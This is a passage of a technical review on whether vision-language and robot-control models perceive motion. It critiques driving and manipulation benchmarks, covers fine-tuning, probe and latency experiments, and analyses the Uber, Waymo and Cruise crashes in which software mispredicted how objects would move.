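| Frames and time series | 62.2% | 76.7% |
| Frames and coordinates | 46.6% | 49.9% |

The model can answer many of the questions once it has the numbers, so misunderstanding the questions can't explain most of its failure. But several of the numbers make the answer nearly obvious. A model that reads "mean speed 7.4 m/s" can say whether the mean speed is below 5 m/s without understanding movement. Accuracy is much lower when the model gets coordinates and has to work out the speed itself. For example, if the car is at 0.0, 2.4 and 4.9 metres at intervals of a third of a second, the model has to divide distance by time to get a speed of about 7 m/s.

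The researchers conclude that frames add almost nothing to the text, citing a gain of only 2.6 points when the frames are restored. But that figure compares the summary without frames to the time series with frames, so the text changed as well. With the summary in both cases, adding the frames lowered balanced accuracy by 4.9 points. The frames seem to have interfered with the model's use of the text, at least with this kind of text.

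### Whether the architecture is at fault

Schäfer and colleagues call the failure structural and architectural. Larger models did only slightly better, and models trained for driving did no better. Raising the frame rate from 3.3 to 10 frames a second improved Qwen3-VL-8B by 0.4 points, and shuffling its frames left the score at 39.0%. They infer from the shuffling result that the fault lies after the vision encoder. However, shuffling can't lower the score much when a model is already close to guessing, and the result doesn't show where in the model the frame order was lost.

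All the models could also share a gap in their training. The three-billion-parameter version of ImpromptuVLA, for example, receives one image from the front camera, plus text giving the car's own state and the last three seconds of history, according to *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026). When the text already gives the car's speed, training does little to teach a model to estimate it from video.

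Separating the two explanations requires changing a model's training while keeping its architecture. Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, in *Mind the Temporal Gap*. They made 1,200 CARLA clips, 200 for each of six movements: forward, backward, left, right, accelerating and decelerating. The camera shows the car from outside, and another object, usually a parked vehicle, provides a fixed reference point. Each question offers two options, such as forward or backward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with a plain prompt.

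| Model | Forward | Backward | Accelerating | Decelerating | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 100 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 | 18.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 100 | 0 | 27.5 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100 | 0 | 99.5 | 3.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 100 | 0 | 99 | 13 | 23 | 97 |
| InternVL3.5 | 100 | 0 | 98.5 | 10.5 | 39 | 95 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 8.5 | 90.5 |

All six models called every reversing car "forward". Cars usually drive forwards, so the models' expectations about what cars normally do could explain this. Such expectations explain the other columns less well, because the models disagree about whether cars turn left or right.

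Sreeram and colleagues also filmed 60 real clips from inside a car, ten per movement, half of them at night. On the 20 forward and backward clips, every model scored 50%. On the 20 left and right clips, Qwen3-VL scored 85% and InternVL3.5 scored 75%, both above the 30% to 70% that guessing would usually give. Some models can therefore extract some information about turning from real footage, though it might come from a cue visible in single frames.

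One labelled example of each movement raised Qwen3-VL's scores to 72.6% on left and right and 77.1% on accelerating and decelerating. Its score on forward and backward stayed at about 50%. Adding step-by-step instructions about how nearby objects should grow or shrink lowered the two improved scores.

#### Probes on the visual features

The researchers next froze the models and trained small classifiers on their visual features, using 320 clips for each pair of movements and holding out 80. The classifiers were one-layer convolutional networks, which can combine neighbouring values in ways a linear probe can't. Using the output of the projector or its equivalent, they distinguished forward from backward movement in 97.5% of held-out clips for Qwen3-VL and 100% for MiniCPM-V 4.5.

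Some probes scored low even though the information was present. For Qwen2.5-VL, the classifier scored 50% before the projector and 97.5% after it. The projector receives only the encoder's output, so it can't add information about a clip, and the first classifier must have missed what was there. For InternVL3.5, the score fell from 100% before the projector to 65% after it, but a second type of classifier reached 96.3% on the same projected features. These results therefore can't show which stage loses information about movement.

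#### Light fine-tuning

In a separate experiment, Sreeram and colleagues trained the models themselves with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights W fixed and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA.

B has r = 16 columns, A has r = 16 rows, and α is 32. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, that means training 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Each pair of movements again had 320 training clips and 80 held-out clips. Of the 18 results, 14 were 100%, and the only one below 96% was VideoLLaMA2's 82.5% on the accelerating and decelerating pair.

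Sreeram and colleagues conclude that the failure "is not architectural capacity". That seems right for these two-way choices, since Qwen3-VL went from calling every car "forward" to answering all 80 held-out clips correctly without a new architecture. It is less clear whether the models learned to use motion. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test single frames or shuffled frames. If the CARLA simulator draws brake lights or turned front wheels, a single frame could be enough to answer correctly. There were too few real videos for fine-tuning, and the trained models' results cover only CARLA.

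This, together with the gains that Lee and colleagues and Luan and colleagues got from training on simple movements, makes it unlikely that architecture alone explains the EgoDyn-Bench scores. One could test this directly by training Qwen3-VL-8B on labelled clips from other drives, with a shuffled-frame control, and then repeating the 14 questions. If the score stayed near 39% even after substantial training, the architectural explanation would be much stronger.

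### Noticing a lane change

Besides their artificial pans and zooms, Sethuraman and colleagues tested models on real driving clips filmed from inside a car. The models had to say whether the car changes lanes. People got all of the 50 clips they watched right, while the models' F1 scores ranged from 14% to 31%. F1 combines missed lane changes with false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

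The published figures imply 200 clips, 118 of them with a lane change. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, reporting a lane change in 24 of the 118 clips that had one (20%) and in about 11 of the 82 that didn't (13%). The difference between these rates is small enough to be chance. A model that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of 74%.

So the low scores mainly reflect a tendency to answer that the car stays in its lane, and they don't show whether the models detected the movement.

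### What wrong answers predict about driving

A model that describes movement badly might still steer well, just as a driver may perform a manoeuvre well without being able to explain it. Finding out requires a closed-loop test, in which the model controls a simulated car and its actions change what it sees next. In an open-loop test, researchers compare the model's planned path with the one a human driver took, and the model's mistakes don't affect what it sees next.

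*DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested 15 models on questions and on closed-loop driving, in which they controlled a car in 100 simulated scenarios. The questions fall into three groups: perception in single images, combining several views or moments, and predicting what happens next. The table shows how closely the models' ranking on each group of questions matched their driving ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

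| Questions | Correlation with driving |
|---|---|
| Perception in single images | 0.66 |
| Combining views or moments | 0.60 |
| Predicting what happens next | 0.42 |

With 15 models, correlations up to about 0.5 can easily arise by chance, so only the first two are reasonably convincing. None of the questions is about the car's own speed or turning. The closest to motion is whether the state of a tracked object changes over a short clip. Its correlation with driving, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.38.

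Most of the models could barely drive. The driving score multiplies route progress, safety and efficiency. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 12.6 on a scale that presumably runs to 100, and the median was 1.1. The correlations are therefore mostly based on models that drive badly, and may not hold for models trained to drive. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that SimLingo, which was trained to drive, has a driving score of 85.94 on Bench2Drive, another closed-loop test. The two scales aren't comparable, but models that include language can clearly drive well in simulation.

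In *DriveHierarchy*, training Qwen3-VL-8B on the kinds of questions it did worst on, without any driving practice, raised its driving score from 0.9 to 8.0. This is better evidence of a link than the correlations, because only the training changed. But three quite different groups of questions (distances and locating objects; counting and positions; and what other road users will do) each raised the score to about 5, so part of the gain may come from something general, such as giving valid commands more often. A control trained on questions unrelated to driving would help settle this.

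Some verbal tests have little predictive value because models can pass them without using the images. In *DriveAction* (2025), GPT-4o chose the right driving decision 88.8% of the time with images and language information, 86.5% without the images, and 81.0% with neither. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) likewise found that six open models make confident driving decisions without visual input.

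He and colleagues replaced ImpromptuVLA's camera image with noise, removed it or scrambled its parts, and measured the effect in open-loop and closed-loop tests. Some changes made little difference while others strongly affected safety, and the pattern depended on the kind of test. These experiments measure how much the model relies on the image, but they can't measure its reliance on visual motion because it receives only one image at a time.

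None of these studies measures whether a model that misjudges movement also drives worse as a result. Researchers could test this by putting a driving model in pairs of scenarios that start from the same picture, one with a parked car ahead and one with an approaching car. They would ask the model whether the other car is moving and separately record when it brakes. If the model answered wrongly but still braked in time, the problem would be in the verbal answer. If it braked late whenever it misjudged the movement, the verbal test would be a useful warning of driving errors.

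### Measuring speed without the camera

The usual reply to these results is that a real car doesn't have to estimate its speed from video. Wheel sensors count rotations. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so repeated scans show how an object's position changes. Radar measures closing speed directly, because movement shifts the frequency of the returning signal:

Δf = 2vf₀ / c,

where f₀ is the frequency of the radar and c the speed of light. For a 77-gigahertz radar and a closing speed of 10 metres a second, the shift is about 5,100 hertz. Dividing the measured distance by the closing speed then gives the time to contact without any pictures.

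This is a strong reply for the car's own motion. In *Dynamics-Informed Vision–Language Models*, Schäfer and Betz note that classical driving systems explicitly use the vehicle's state and physical limits, and they propose giving language-based models the same information as a separate input. They also warn that a model may learn to ignore this input or use it as a shortcut.

A driving model can use the car's speed reading as a shortcut. Suppose a model always predicts that the car will continue at its current 10 metres a second. While the driving is steady, its open-loop error is zero. If the human driver brakes at 3 m/s², the prediction is off by 1.5 metres after one second and 13.5 metres after three. Because most recorded driving is steady, such a model can have a low average error and still fail whenever something in the picture calls for braking. Earlier studies cited by He and colleagues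 suggest that driving models in open-loop tests may rely heavily on the car's own state and past path.

Wheel sensors measure only the car's own movement, and radar directly measures only movement towards or away from the car. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb and walks straight across the road has almost the same closing speed as the lamppost beside them. To detect the crossing, the system has to compare the pedestrian's position at two moments, whether it gets those positions from a camera, lidar or radar.

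## Robot arms and moving objects

A robot arm that takes a cup off a moving belt needs the cup's position at two moments to predict where the gripper should close. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) for robot arms receive only the current image from each camera. *TemporalFlow-VLA* (2026) notes that π0 and π0.5, two widely used open VLAs from Physical Intelligence, base their movements largely on the current observation.

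### From one image to a series of movements

π0.5 produces its movements with an action head, which starts with a list of random numbers, A, and improves it in several small steps:

A_new = A + δ · v(A, o),

where o stands for the images and the instruction, v is the change the network predicts, and δ is the size of the step. After the last step, A contains an action chunk, a series of commands for the next fraction of a second or so. The robot carries out some or all of these commands, then switches to a chunk based on newer images. Carrying out more of them saves computing and keeps the motion smooth, while carrying out fewer lets the robot react sooner.

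An object moving at 0.2 metres a second travels 10 centimetres while the robot follows a half-second chunk of commands, but only 1 centimetre if the robot switches to a new chunk every 50 milliseconds. A long chunk can still be accurate if its commands allow for the movement, for example by aiming 8 centimetres further along at 0.4 seconds. But a model given a single image can't predict the direction of movement unless all the objects in its training data moved the same way, as on a conveyor belt.

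Computing the chunk also takes time. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, measure the average age of the image behind each command. If the robot waits L steps for each chunk and then carries out H commands, one per step, the average age is

(H − 1)/2 + L.

With five commands of 50 milliseconds each and a wait of 100 milliseconds, this comes to four steps, or 200 milliseconds, in which the object moves 4 centimetres. The robot also stands still for two of every seven steps. It can avoid the pauses by computing the next chunk while it carries out the current one. If it starts each computation as soon as the last one ends, and skips the commands whose time has already passed, the average age is

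(3L − 1)/2,

or 125 milliseconds in this example. The price is a new computation every two steps instead of every seven.

### Tests with moving targets

Wen and colleagues tested three open VLAs (π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2) on four simulated tasks: dropping a package into a moving basket, setting a bowl on a moving plate, taking a bowl off a moving cabinet, and opening a drawer in that cabinet. The models succeeded nearly every time when the targets were still. When the targets moved at 0.1 metres a second, adding a 100-millisecond delay lowered success from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. Outdated images mainly hurt tasks that need precision, such as placing the bowl on the plate, while pauses mainly hurt tasks that need continuous motion.

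In *Towards Generalizable Robotic Manipulation in Dynamic Environments*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared performance on the same 35 simulated tasks with still and moving objects. The moving objects travelled in a straight line at up to 0.1 metres a second. The table shows average success for two VLAs and for ACT, a smaller network without a language model.

| Model | Trained and tested on still objects | Trained on still, tested on moving | Trained and tested on moving objects |
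|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27.7% | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.5% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| π0.5 | 44.8% | 7.5% | 9.6% |

Slow computation probably doesn't explain these drops, because the test doesn't include realistic delays. Fang and colleagues blame the models' reliance on a single image, and the way they made the training demonstrations supports this. They first recorded how long the arm needs, T, to reach a still object at position p_end. Then they started the object at

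p_start = p_end − v·T

and replayed the same arm movement, so that arm and object arrived together. If T is three seconds and the object moves at 0.08 metres a second, the arm has to aim 24 centimetres away from where the object starts. In another demonstration, the object may start in the same place but move the opposite way, so the arm aims 24 centimetres to the other side. A model that receives only the first image can't predict both movements, however many demonstrations it trains on.

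Moving objects also make the test harder because a trial fails as soon as the object leaves the camera's view, which gives the arm less time to try again.

Speed made surprisingly little difference. On ten of the tasks, π0.5 succeeded 10.9% of the time when the maximum speed was 0.05 metres a second, and 10.5% when it varied between 0.5 and 1.5. PUMA, a model that Fang and colleagues built for moving objects, scored 19.9% and 18.3%. They attribute PUMA's stability to its motion input, but π0.5 has no such input and was just as stable. The actual speeds may have differed less than the settings did, because an object moving at a metre a second would cross most tabletops in about a second, and the program that generates the movements rejects paths that leave the workspace.

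### Past frames and computing time

To measure how much a robot gains from perceiving motion, an experimenter has to add past frames without changing the computing time. Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *DynamicVLA* with a small vision-language-action model, which they trained on 200,000 simulated demonstrations, most of them with moving objects. Each version of the model took about 0.23 seconds to compute a chunk of actions.

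| Images the model receives from each camera | Success |
|---|---|
| Current image only | 38.2% |
| Current image and one from 40 milliseconds earlier | 43.4% |
| Current image and one from 80 milliseconds earlier | 47.1% |
| Current image and one from 120 milliseconds earlier | 46.9% |
| Current image and the three before it | 47.1% |

If each result comes from 1,800 trials, as in the main comparison, differences of up to about three points could be chance. The gain from a second image is much larger. It also depends on the interval between the images, so having more images can't be the whole explanation. An object moving at half a metre a second shifts 2 centimetres in 40 milliseconds and 4 centimetres in 80, and the larger shift is easier to detect.

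Xie and colleagues also varied the timing while keeping the images the same. Their model outputs commands in chunks of 20, each covering 0.8 seconds, and the first six or so commands are out of date by the time a chunk is ready. Skipping these commands and keeping the robot moving while the model computed gave the 47.1% success rate in the table. Success fell to 39.7% when the robot carried out the outdated commands, to 36.1% when it paused for each computation, and to 30.3% when it did both. Adding the two timing changes to SmolVLA, without retraining it, raised its success rate from 12.7% to 25.6%. Many failures with moving objects therefore come from timing rather than from what the model perceives.

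An extra delay of 160 milliseconds didn't lower the success rate of Xie and colleagues' model, but 320 milliseconds lowered it to 41.9%. The scores at 0, 80 and 160 milliseconds of extra delay are identical to two decimals, which is odd, since a change in timing should affect at least a few trials. In Wen and colleagues' test, a delay of 100 milliseconds caused a large drop, possibly because Wen and colleagues' models learned from scenes in which nothing moved by itself, while Xie and colleagues' model learned from moving objects and can aim ahead of them. The tasks also differ, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation.

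Replacing the vision encoder with a slower one raised the computing time to 0.52 seconds and lowered success to 28.9%, which Xie and colleagues present as support for fast encoding. But with the original encoder and 320 milliseconds of added delay, the model still succeeded 41.9% of the time, even though the total time was slightly longer, at about 0.55 seconds. Delay seems to account for only about 5 of the 18 points lost with the slower encoder. The rest of the loss probably comes from other differences between the encoders.

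### Giving the model the motion directly

PUMA receives optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture has moved. A conventional program calculates this map from past frames. During training, PUMA also has to predict features of the target object at several future moments. The table shows what each of these contributed on the 35 tasks.

| Input and training | Success |
|---|---|
| Current images only | 10.9% |
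| With optical flow | 11.7% |
| With optical flow, predicting 2 future moments | 14.8% |
| With past frames instead of flow, predicting 2 future moments | 8.2% |
| With optical flow, predicting 4 future moments | 17.2% |

With 100 trials per task, the gain from optical flow alone could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from combining optical flow with prediction. PUMA and π0.5 take about the same time to compute, 104 and 103 milliseconds, so faster computation can't explain why PUMA did better. On real robots, with objects pulled by transparent strings, PUMA succeeded in 42% of trials and π0.5 in 24%.

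The program calculates the flow from past frames shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, so the flow can't contain more information about the movement than those frames do. The model apparently failed to work out the movement from the frames by itself. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' model did better when they subtracted the frames for it. Xie and colleagues' model did benefit from raw frames, perhaps because it had more training with moving objects. Chang and Deng (2026), in *DynaWM*, propose a third option, in which a newer version of V-JEPA extracts features from past views and passes them to a network that revises an existing VLA's movements.

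Knowing how an object will move isn't always enough for a robot arm to handle it. When Fang and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT the object's exact future path, its success rate rose only from 9.1% to 10.3%. A score that also credits getting close to the object rose from 24.1 to 32.0, so the arm followed the object better but still usually failed to handle it, and its movements were often jittery. Fang and colleagues blame the lack of past frames, but a model that has the exact future path hardly needs past frames to estimate the motion. At least part of the problem therefore seems to be controlling the arm near a moving object.

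Some instructions require the robot to compare movements, such as "place the slower ball into the paper bowl". Xie and colleagues' model succeeded in 33.5% of simulated trials that tested motion perception, compared with 60.5% of those that tested its reactions to objects at different speeds. If each instruction offered two objects, a robot that chose at random but handled objects as well as in the reaction trials would succeed about 30% of the time. Catching a moving object therefore doesn't show that a model can tell which of two objects is faster.

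### Correcting the movement without knowing the speed

A robot arm may not need to estimate speed if it takes new images often enough to keep moving towards wherever the object is now. The results partly support this. Xie and colleagues' model succeeded four fifths as often with only the current image as it did with two images. In Wen and colleagues' test, models trained on still scenes succeeded in 71.5% and 86.5% of trials in the two tasks above when there was no delay.

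However, an arm that only moves towards the object's current position stays behind it. Suppose the robot takes a new image every Δ seconds and each time closes a fraction c of the gap, e, between gripper and object. If the object stands still, the gap shrinks towards zero. If the object moves away at speed v, it adds vΔ to the gap between corrections. The gap stops shrinking when each correction only makes up for what the object has gained:

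c·e = vΔ, so e = vΔ/c.

If the image is also τ seconds old when the arm moves, the arm aims at a point vτ behind the object. The total lag just before each correction is

e = v(τ + Δ/c).

If an arm gets a new image every 50 milliseconds, closes a quarter of the gap each time and has a delay of 100 milliseconds, an object moving at 0.2 metres a second stays 6 centimetres ahead of it. At 0.02 metres a second, the lag is 6 millimetres, which many grippers can tolerate. A wide basket also tolerates more lag than a narrow plate. Closing more of the gap each time reduces the lag, but an arm that makes large corrections based on old images can overshoot.

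A controller with memory can remove the lag. It adds a stored correction to each movement and increases that correction while the arm is behind. Once the arm has caught up, the correction equals vΔ, the distance the object moves between images. The controller has then estimated the object's speed without comparing two images. A model that receives only the current image and the arm's position has nowhere to store such a correction.

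Fang and colleagues observed this kind of lag in models that use a single frame. The gripper stayed behind the object, and the distance grew with the object's speed. They describe it as a recurring failure but don't report measured distances. Measuring the lag at several speeds would show whether a model aims ahead. The lag should double when the speed doubles if the model only chases the object, but stay near zero if it estimates the speed correctly.

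### Reaching for a remembered place

Frequent images don't help if the model hardly uses the object's position in them. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the scenes of LIBERO, a common simulated test whose scenes nearly match those used for training. In one example, they removed a bottle of salad dressing, and the arm still went to the bottle's usual place and grasped at the air. This example illustrates the failure but doesn't measure how often it happens. They also moved the target objects by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4, although such models succeed more than 90% of the time in the unchanged test.

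In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in the scene. Five of the six vision-language-action models (VLAs) they tested then closed the gripper almost only where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. In π0.5, attention from the object's name did follow the object to its new position.

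Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect π0.5's movement. Under a stricter count, the unchanged model made 29 successful reaches. When they stopped the image tokens from using the instruction, the count fell to 0. When they stopped the action head from using it directly, the count rose to 64. The model therefore does use the object's current position, but the direct route pulls the arm back towards the remembered place. As with the direction of motion in LLaVA-Video-7B, the model had the information but didn't always produce the right output.

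In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed tests that mask the object, its surroundings or the background in the camera image to show which parts of the scene a model depends on. They also blocked both routes that carry the instruction inside the model π0.5, and it still completed 70.5% of the tasks in one LIBERO set and 71.5% in another. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, it completed 10.5%, about what it would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. So when each task has its own scene, the model can often infer the task from the picture alone.

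The same reliance on appearance shows up when the scene and the instruction conflict. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that one robot model carried out the instructed task in 97% of trials when only the instruction indicated which task to do, but in none when the layout of the scene suggested a different one. Another model, π0.5, followed the instruction in 28% of the conflict trials and completed neither task in 42%.

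Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, showed that models can also rely on the camera's viewpoint instead of the instruction. They trained models on two tasks, each filmed from its own angle, then swapped the angles. Some models carried out the task that matched the angle and ignored the instruction. SmolVLA didn't, although it did follow the scene instead of the instruction in Zhang and colleagues' test. Versions of SmolVLA with a different vision-language model generally did worse, so the training data alone don't determine whether a model learns the shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues reduced the problem by making the task harder to identify from the visual tokens during training, which often removed the shortcut completely.

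All these shortcut experiments concern the scene's layout, remembered places or the camera's viewpoint, which a single image can show. The target objects didn't move by themselves, so the results don't show that the models rely on appearance when it conflicts with motion. Xie and colleagues' model receives two images in order, so an experimenter could test this directly by swapping them while an object rolls past and changing nothing else. If the model uses the order to aim ahead of the object, the arm should reach to the wrong side of it.

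## Road accidents in which software misjudged how something would move

In three accidents between 2018 and 2023, automated cars run by Uber, Waymo and Cruise hit something after their software wrongly predicted where it would go. The accidents show what can happen when a prediction depends more on what an object is, or which way it points, than on how it moves. None of the cars is known to have used a video-language model, and their software may have failed for a different internal reason than the models in the earlier tests.

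### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road where there was no crosswalk. Most of the details here come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

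Uber's software used lidar, radar and cameras to detect objects, and classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then gave the object a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. To predict a path, the software combined this goal with the object's tracking history (the places where the sensors had detected it before).

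Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. It also assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as standing still. The table shows how this affected the predictions about the woman.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Usable tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, first detection by radar | None |
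| 5.2 | Other | None, first detection by lidar | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None, class changed | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | 0.3 seconds | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Lost at each change | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None, class changed | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | 0.1 seconds | Along the left lane |
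| 1.5 | Other | None, class changed | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | None, class changed | Along the car's own lane |

The radar estimated her speed when it first detected her, and the lidar kept measuring her position. But each time the software reclassified her, it had only one position from which to predict her path. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, she would have covered about 3.6 metres, roughly the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, but the prediction at 2.6 seconds used none of that movement.

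The lost history doesn't explain every wrong prediction. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the class had stayed the same briefly and the software did use the history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the road. A person walks only about 40 centimetres in 0.3 seconds and 14 in 0.1, so her sideways movement may have been too small to affect the prediction, or the goal assumed for a vehicle or bicycle may have outweighed it. Rerunning the recorded data with her class fixed as "vehicle" and her full history available would help distinguish these explanations. If the predicted path still followed the lane, the class was overriding the motion.

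The software never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it could have used her measured velocity to predict that she would cross, even though it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the woman was in the car's own lane, so the software predicted a bicycle travelling along that lane. That prediction triggered the alarm, but the software still hadn't predicted that she was crossing.

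### From the wrong path to late braking

The software's wrong predictions used up the time the car needed to stop. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, travelling at 20 metres a second. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but could increase the braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. The car would have covered about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before it stopped, 42 in all. A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would therefore have left just enough room if the software had reacted at once, but by 1.2 seconds before impact only about 22 metres remained.

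The software classed any situation that required braking beyond those limits as an emergency and held back the braking for one second, so that it could check the hazard or the safety operator at the wheel could take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, needless manoeuvres. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her. Without the delay, but with the same limits on braking, it would still have been travelling at more than 30 mph.

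The NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The crash would not have happened without the software's wrong predictions, but the operator was supposed to catch such errors.

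Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The company also removed the one-second delay and let the braking build up four times as fast. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version and reported that it classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This was Uber's own simulation, and it doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions would have helped by itself, because the new version included other changes and also recognised her as a pedestrian.

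### The emergency brake that Uber switched off

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brake, which used a radar and a camera to detect vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It was off during the crash because Uber's system deactivated it whenever the car drove itself. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because both radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

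Volvo simulated what the emergency brake would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The brake acted 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations, it slowed the car enough for her to get out of the way, and in the other three, it cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and the car was travelling at about 43 to 44 mph, close to the 43 mph limit for the brake's pedestrian detection. The brake also had to recognise her, so it did not rely purely on motion, but it used its own sensors and software, so a misclassification by Uber's system would not have affected it. Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and left the emergency brake on.

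### A pickup that didn't move the way it pointed

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove straight along the centre turn lane, while the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo robotaxi coming up from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

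Waymo says in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that its software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. Its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), adds that the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned at a significant angle. The pickup was facing backwards, so these were presumably its front wheels, and they kept it from following in the tow truck's tracks.

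This is a real version of the toy car that someone pulls backwards, since the pickup's orientation suggested one direction and its movement showed another. Vehicles normally travel roughly the way they point, so a program can often predict their paths from their orientation. If a vehicle moves at speed v and points at an angle θ to the road, this rule predicts that after t seconds it will have moved sideways by

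v · t · sin θ.

A vehicle angled 10 degrees to its lane and moving along its own length at 10 metres a second would shift 3.5 metres sideways in two seconds, about a lane's width. The pickup was moving straight along the road. A program that assumed vehicles move along their own length could have expected it to clear the lane when it was going to stay there. Waymo hasn't published the path its software predicted, so this is only a plausible explanation.

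It also hasn't said whether the software measured the pickup's movement correctly. But it describes the error as one of predicting future motion, not detecting the pickup, which suggests the software had a reasonable estimate of the current movement but let the pickup's orientation influence its prediction. The mismatch was persistent, so the sensors had time to record the pickup moving straight ahead more than once. The second collision suggests the error was systematic, though both cars met the same unusual vehicle.

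Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, but neither document describes the change. The new software might give more weight to measured movement. Or it might recognise towed vehicles as a special case, or keep further away from them. Either of the last two changes would prevent this kind of collision, but the software could still make the same mistake with something else that doesn't move in the direction it points, such as a car sliding on ice.

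### A bus with its front section out of sight

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise explains in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) that the car's software first detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop. Then the rear section blocked the car's view of the front, and the bus began to slow. The software wrongly predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and that the rear would move with it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report.

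The type of vehicle affected this prediction. Autoblog (2023) reports that the software had recognised that the bus could bend, so it predicted that the rear section would follow the front. Such buses do move that way, but the software mistakenly based its prediction on the front section, which the sensors could no longer detect. It could have used the same connection to correct the error, because if the rear section slows down, the front must be slowing down too.

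Cruise doesn't say whether its software measured the slowing of the rear section in time. If it did, the software gave that measurement less weight than the hidden front section; otherwise, the car also had trouble detecting motion. Orientation and outward appearance don't seem to have misled the software, so the case is closer to an event expectation than to a conflict between appearance and motion.

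The San Francisco collision also shows that keeping more past information isn't always the solution. In Tempe, the software dropped earlier positions that it needed, while in San Francisco it kept an assumption about the front section when newer information about the rear should have replaced it. Cruise traced the problem to a software release of 12 January 2023 and updated its 300 affected systems two days after the collision, again without describing the change.

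### Checking for a collision without a class

A simple check could have used only positions and speeds. Suppose an object is x metres ahead and y metres to the side of the car's path. The car is closing the distance at c metres a second, and the object is moving towards its path at u metres a second. If nothing changes speed, the time to contact is t = x/c. By that time, the object's distance to the side is

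y − u·t.

The check predicts a collision if, when the car draws level with a person, the sideways distance between them will be smaller than the space the car needs. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second, and a pedestrian 60 metres ahead and 4.2 metres to the side is walking towards its path at 1.4 metres a second. The car draws level in 3 seconds, when the sideways distance is zero. If a program treats the same person as standing still, or as cycling along the next lane, it predicts that the car will pass 4.2 metres away.

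The calculation works the same way for a pedestrian, a bicycle or an unknown object. In Phoenix, the pickup was already partly in the robotaxi's path and was moving straight ahead, so a check that ignored its orientation would have predicted a collision. Since the two vehicles' speeds differed little, there should also have been time to brake. In San Francisco, measuring the gap to the back of the bus and how fast it was shrinking would have been enough, whatever the front was doing. Neither Waymo nor Cruise says whether its cars had such a check at the time.

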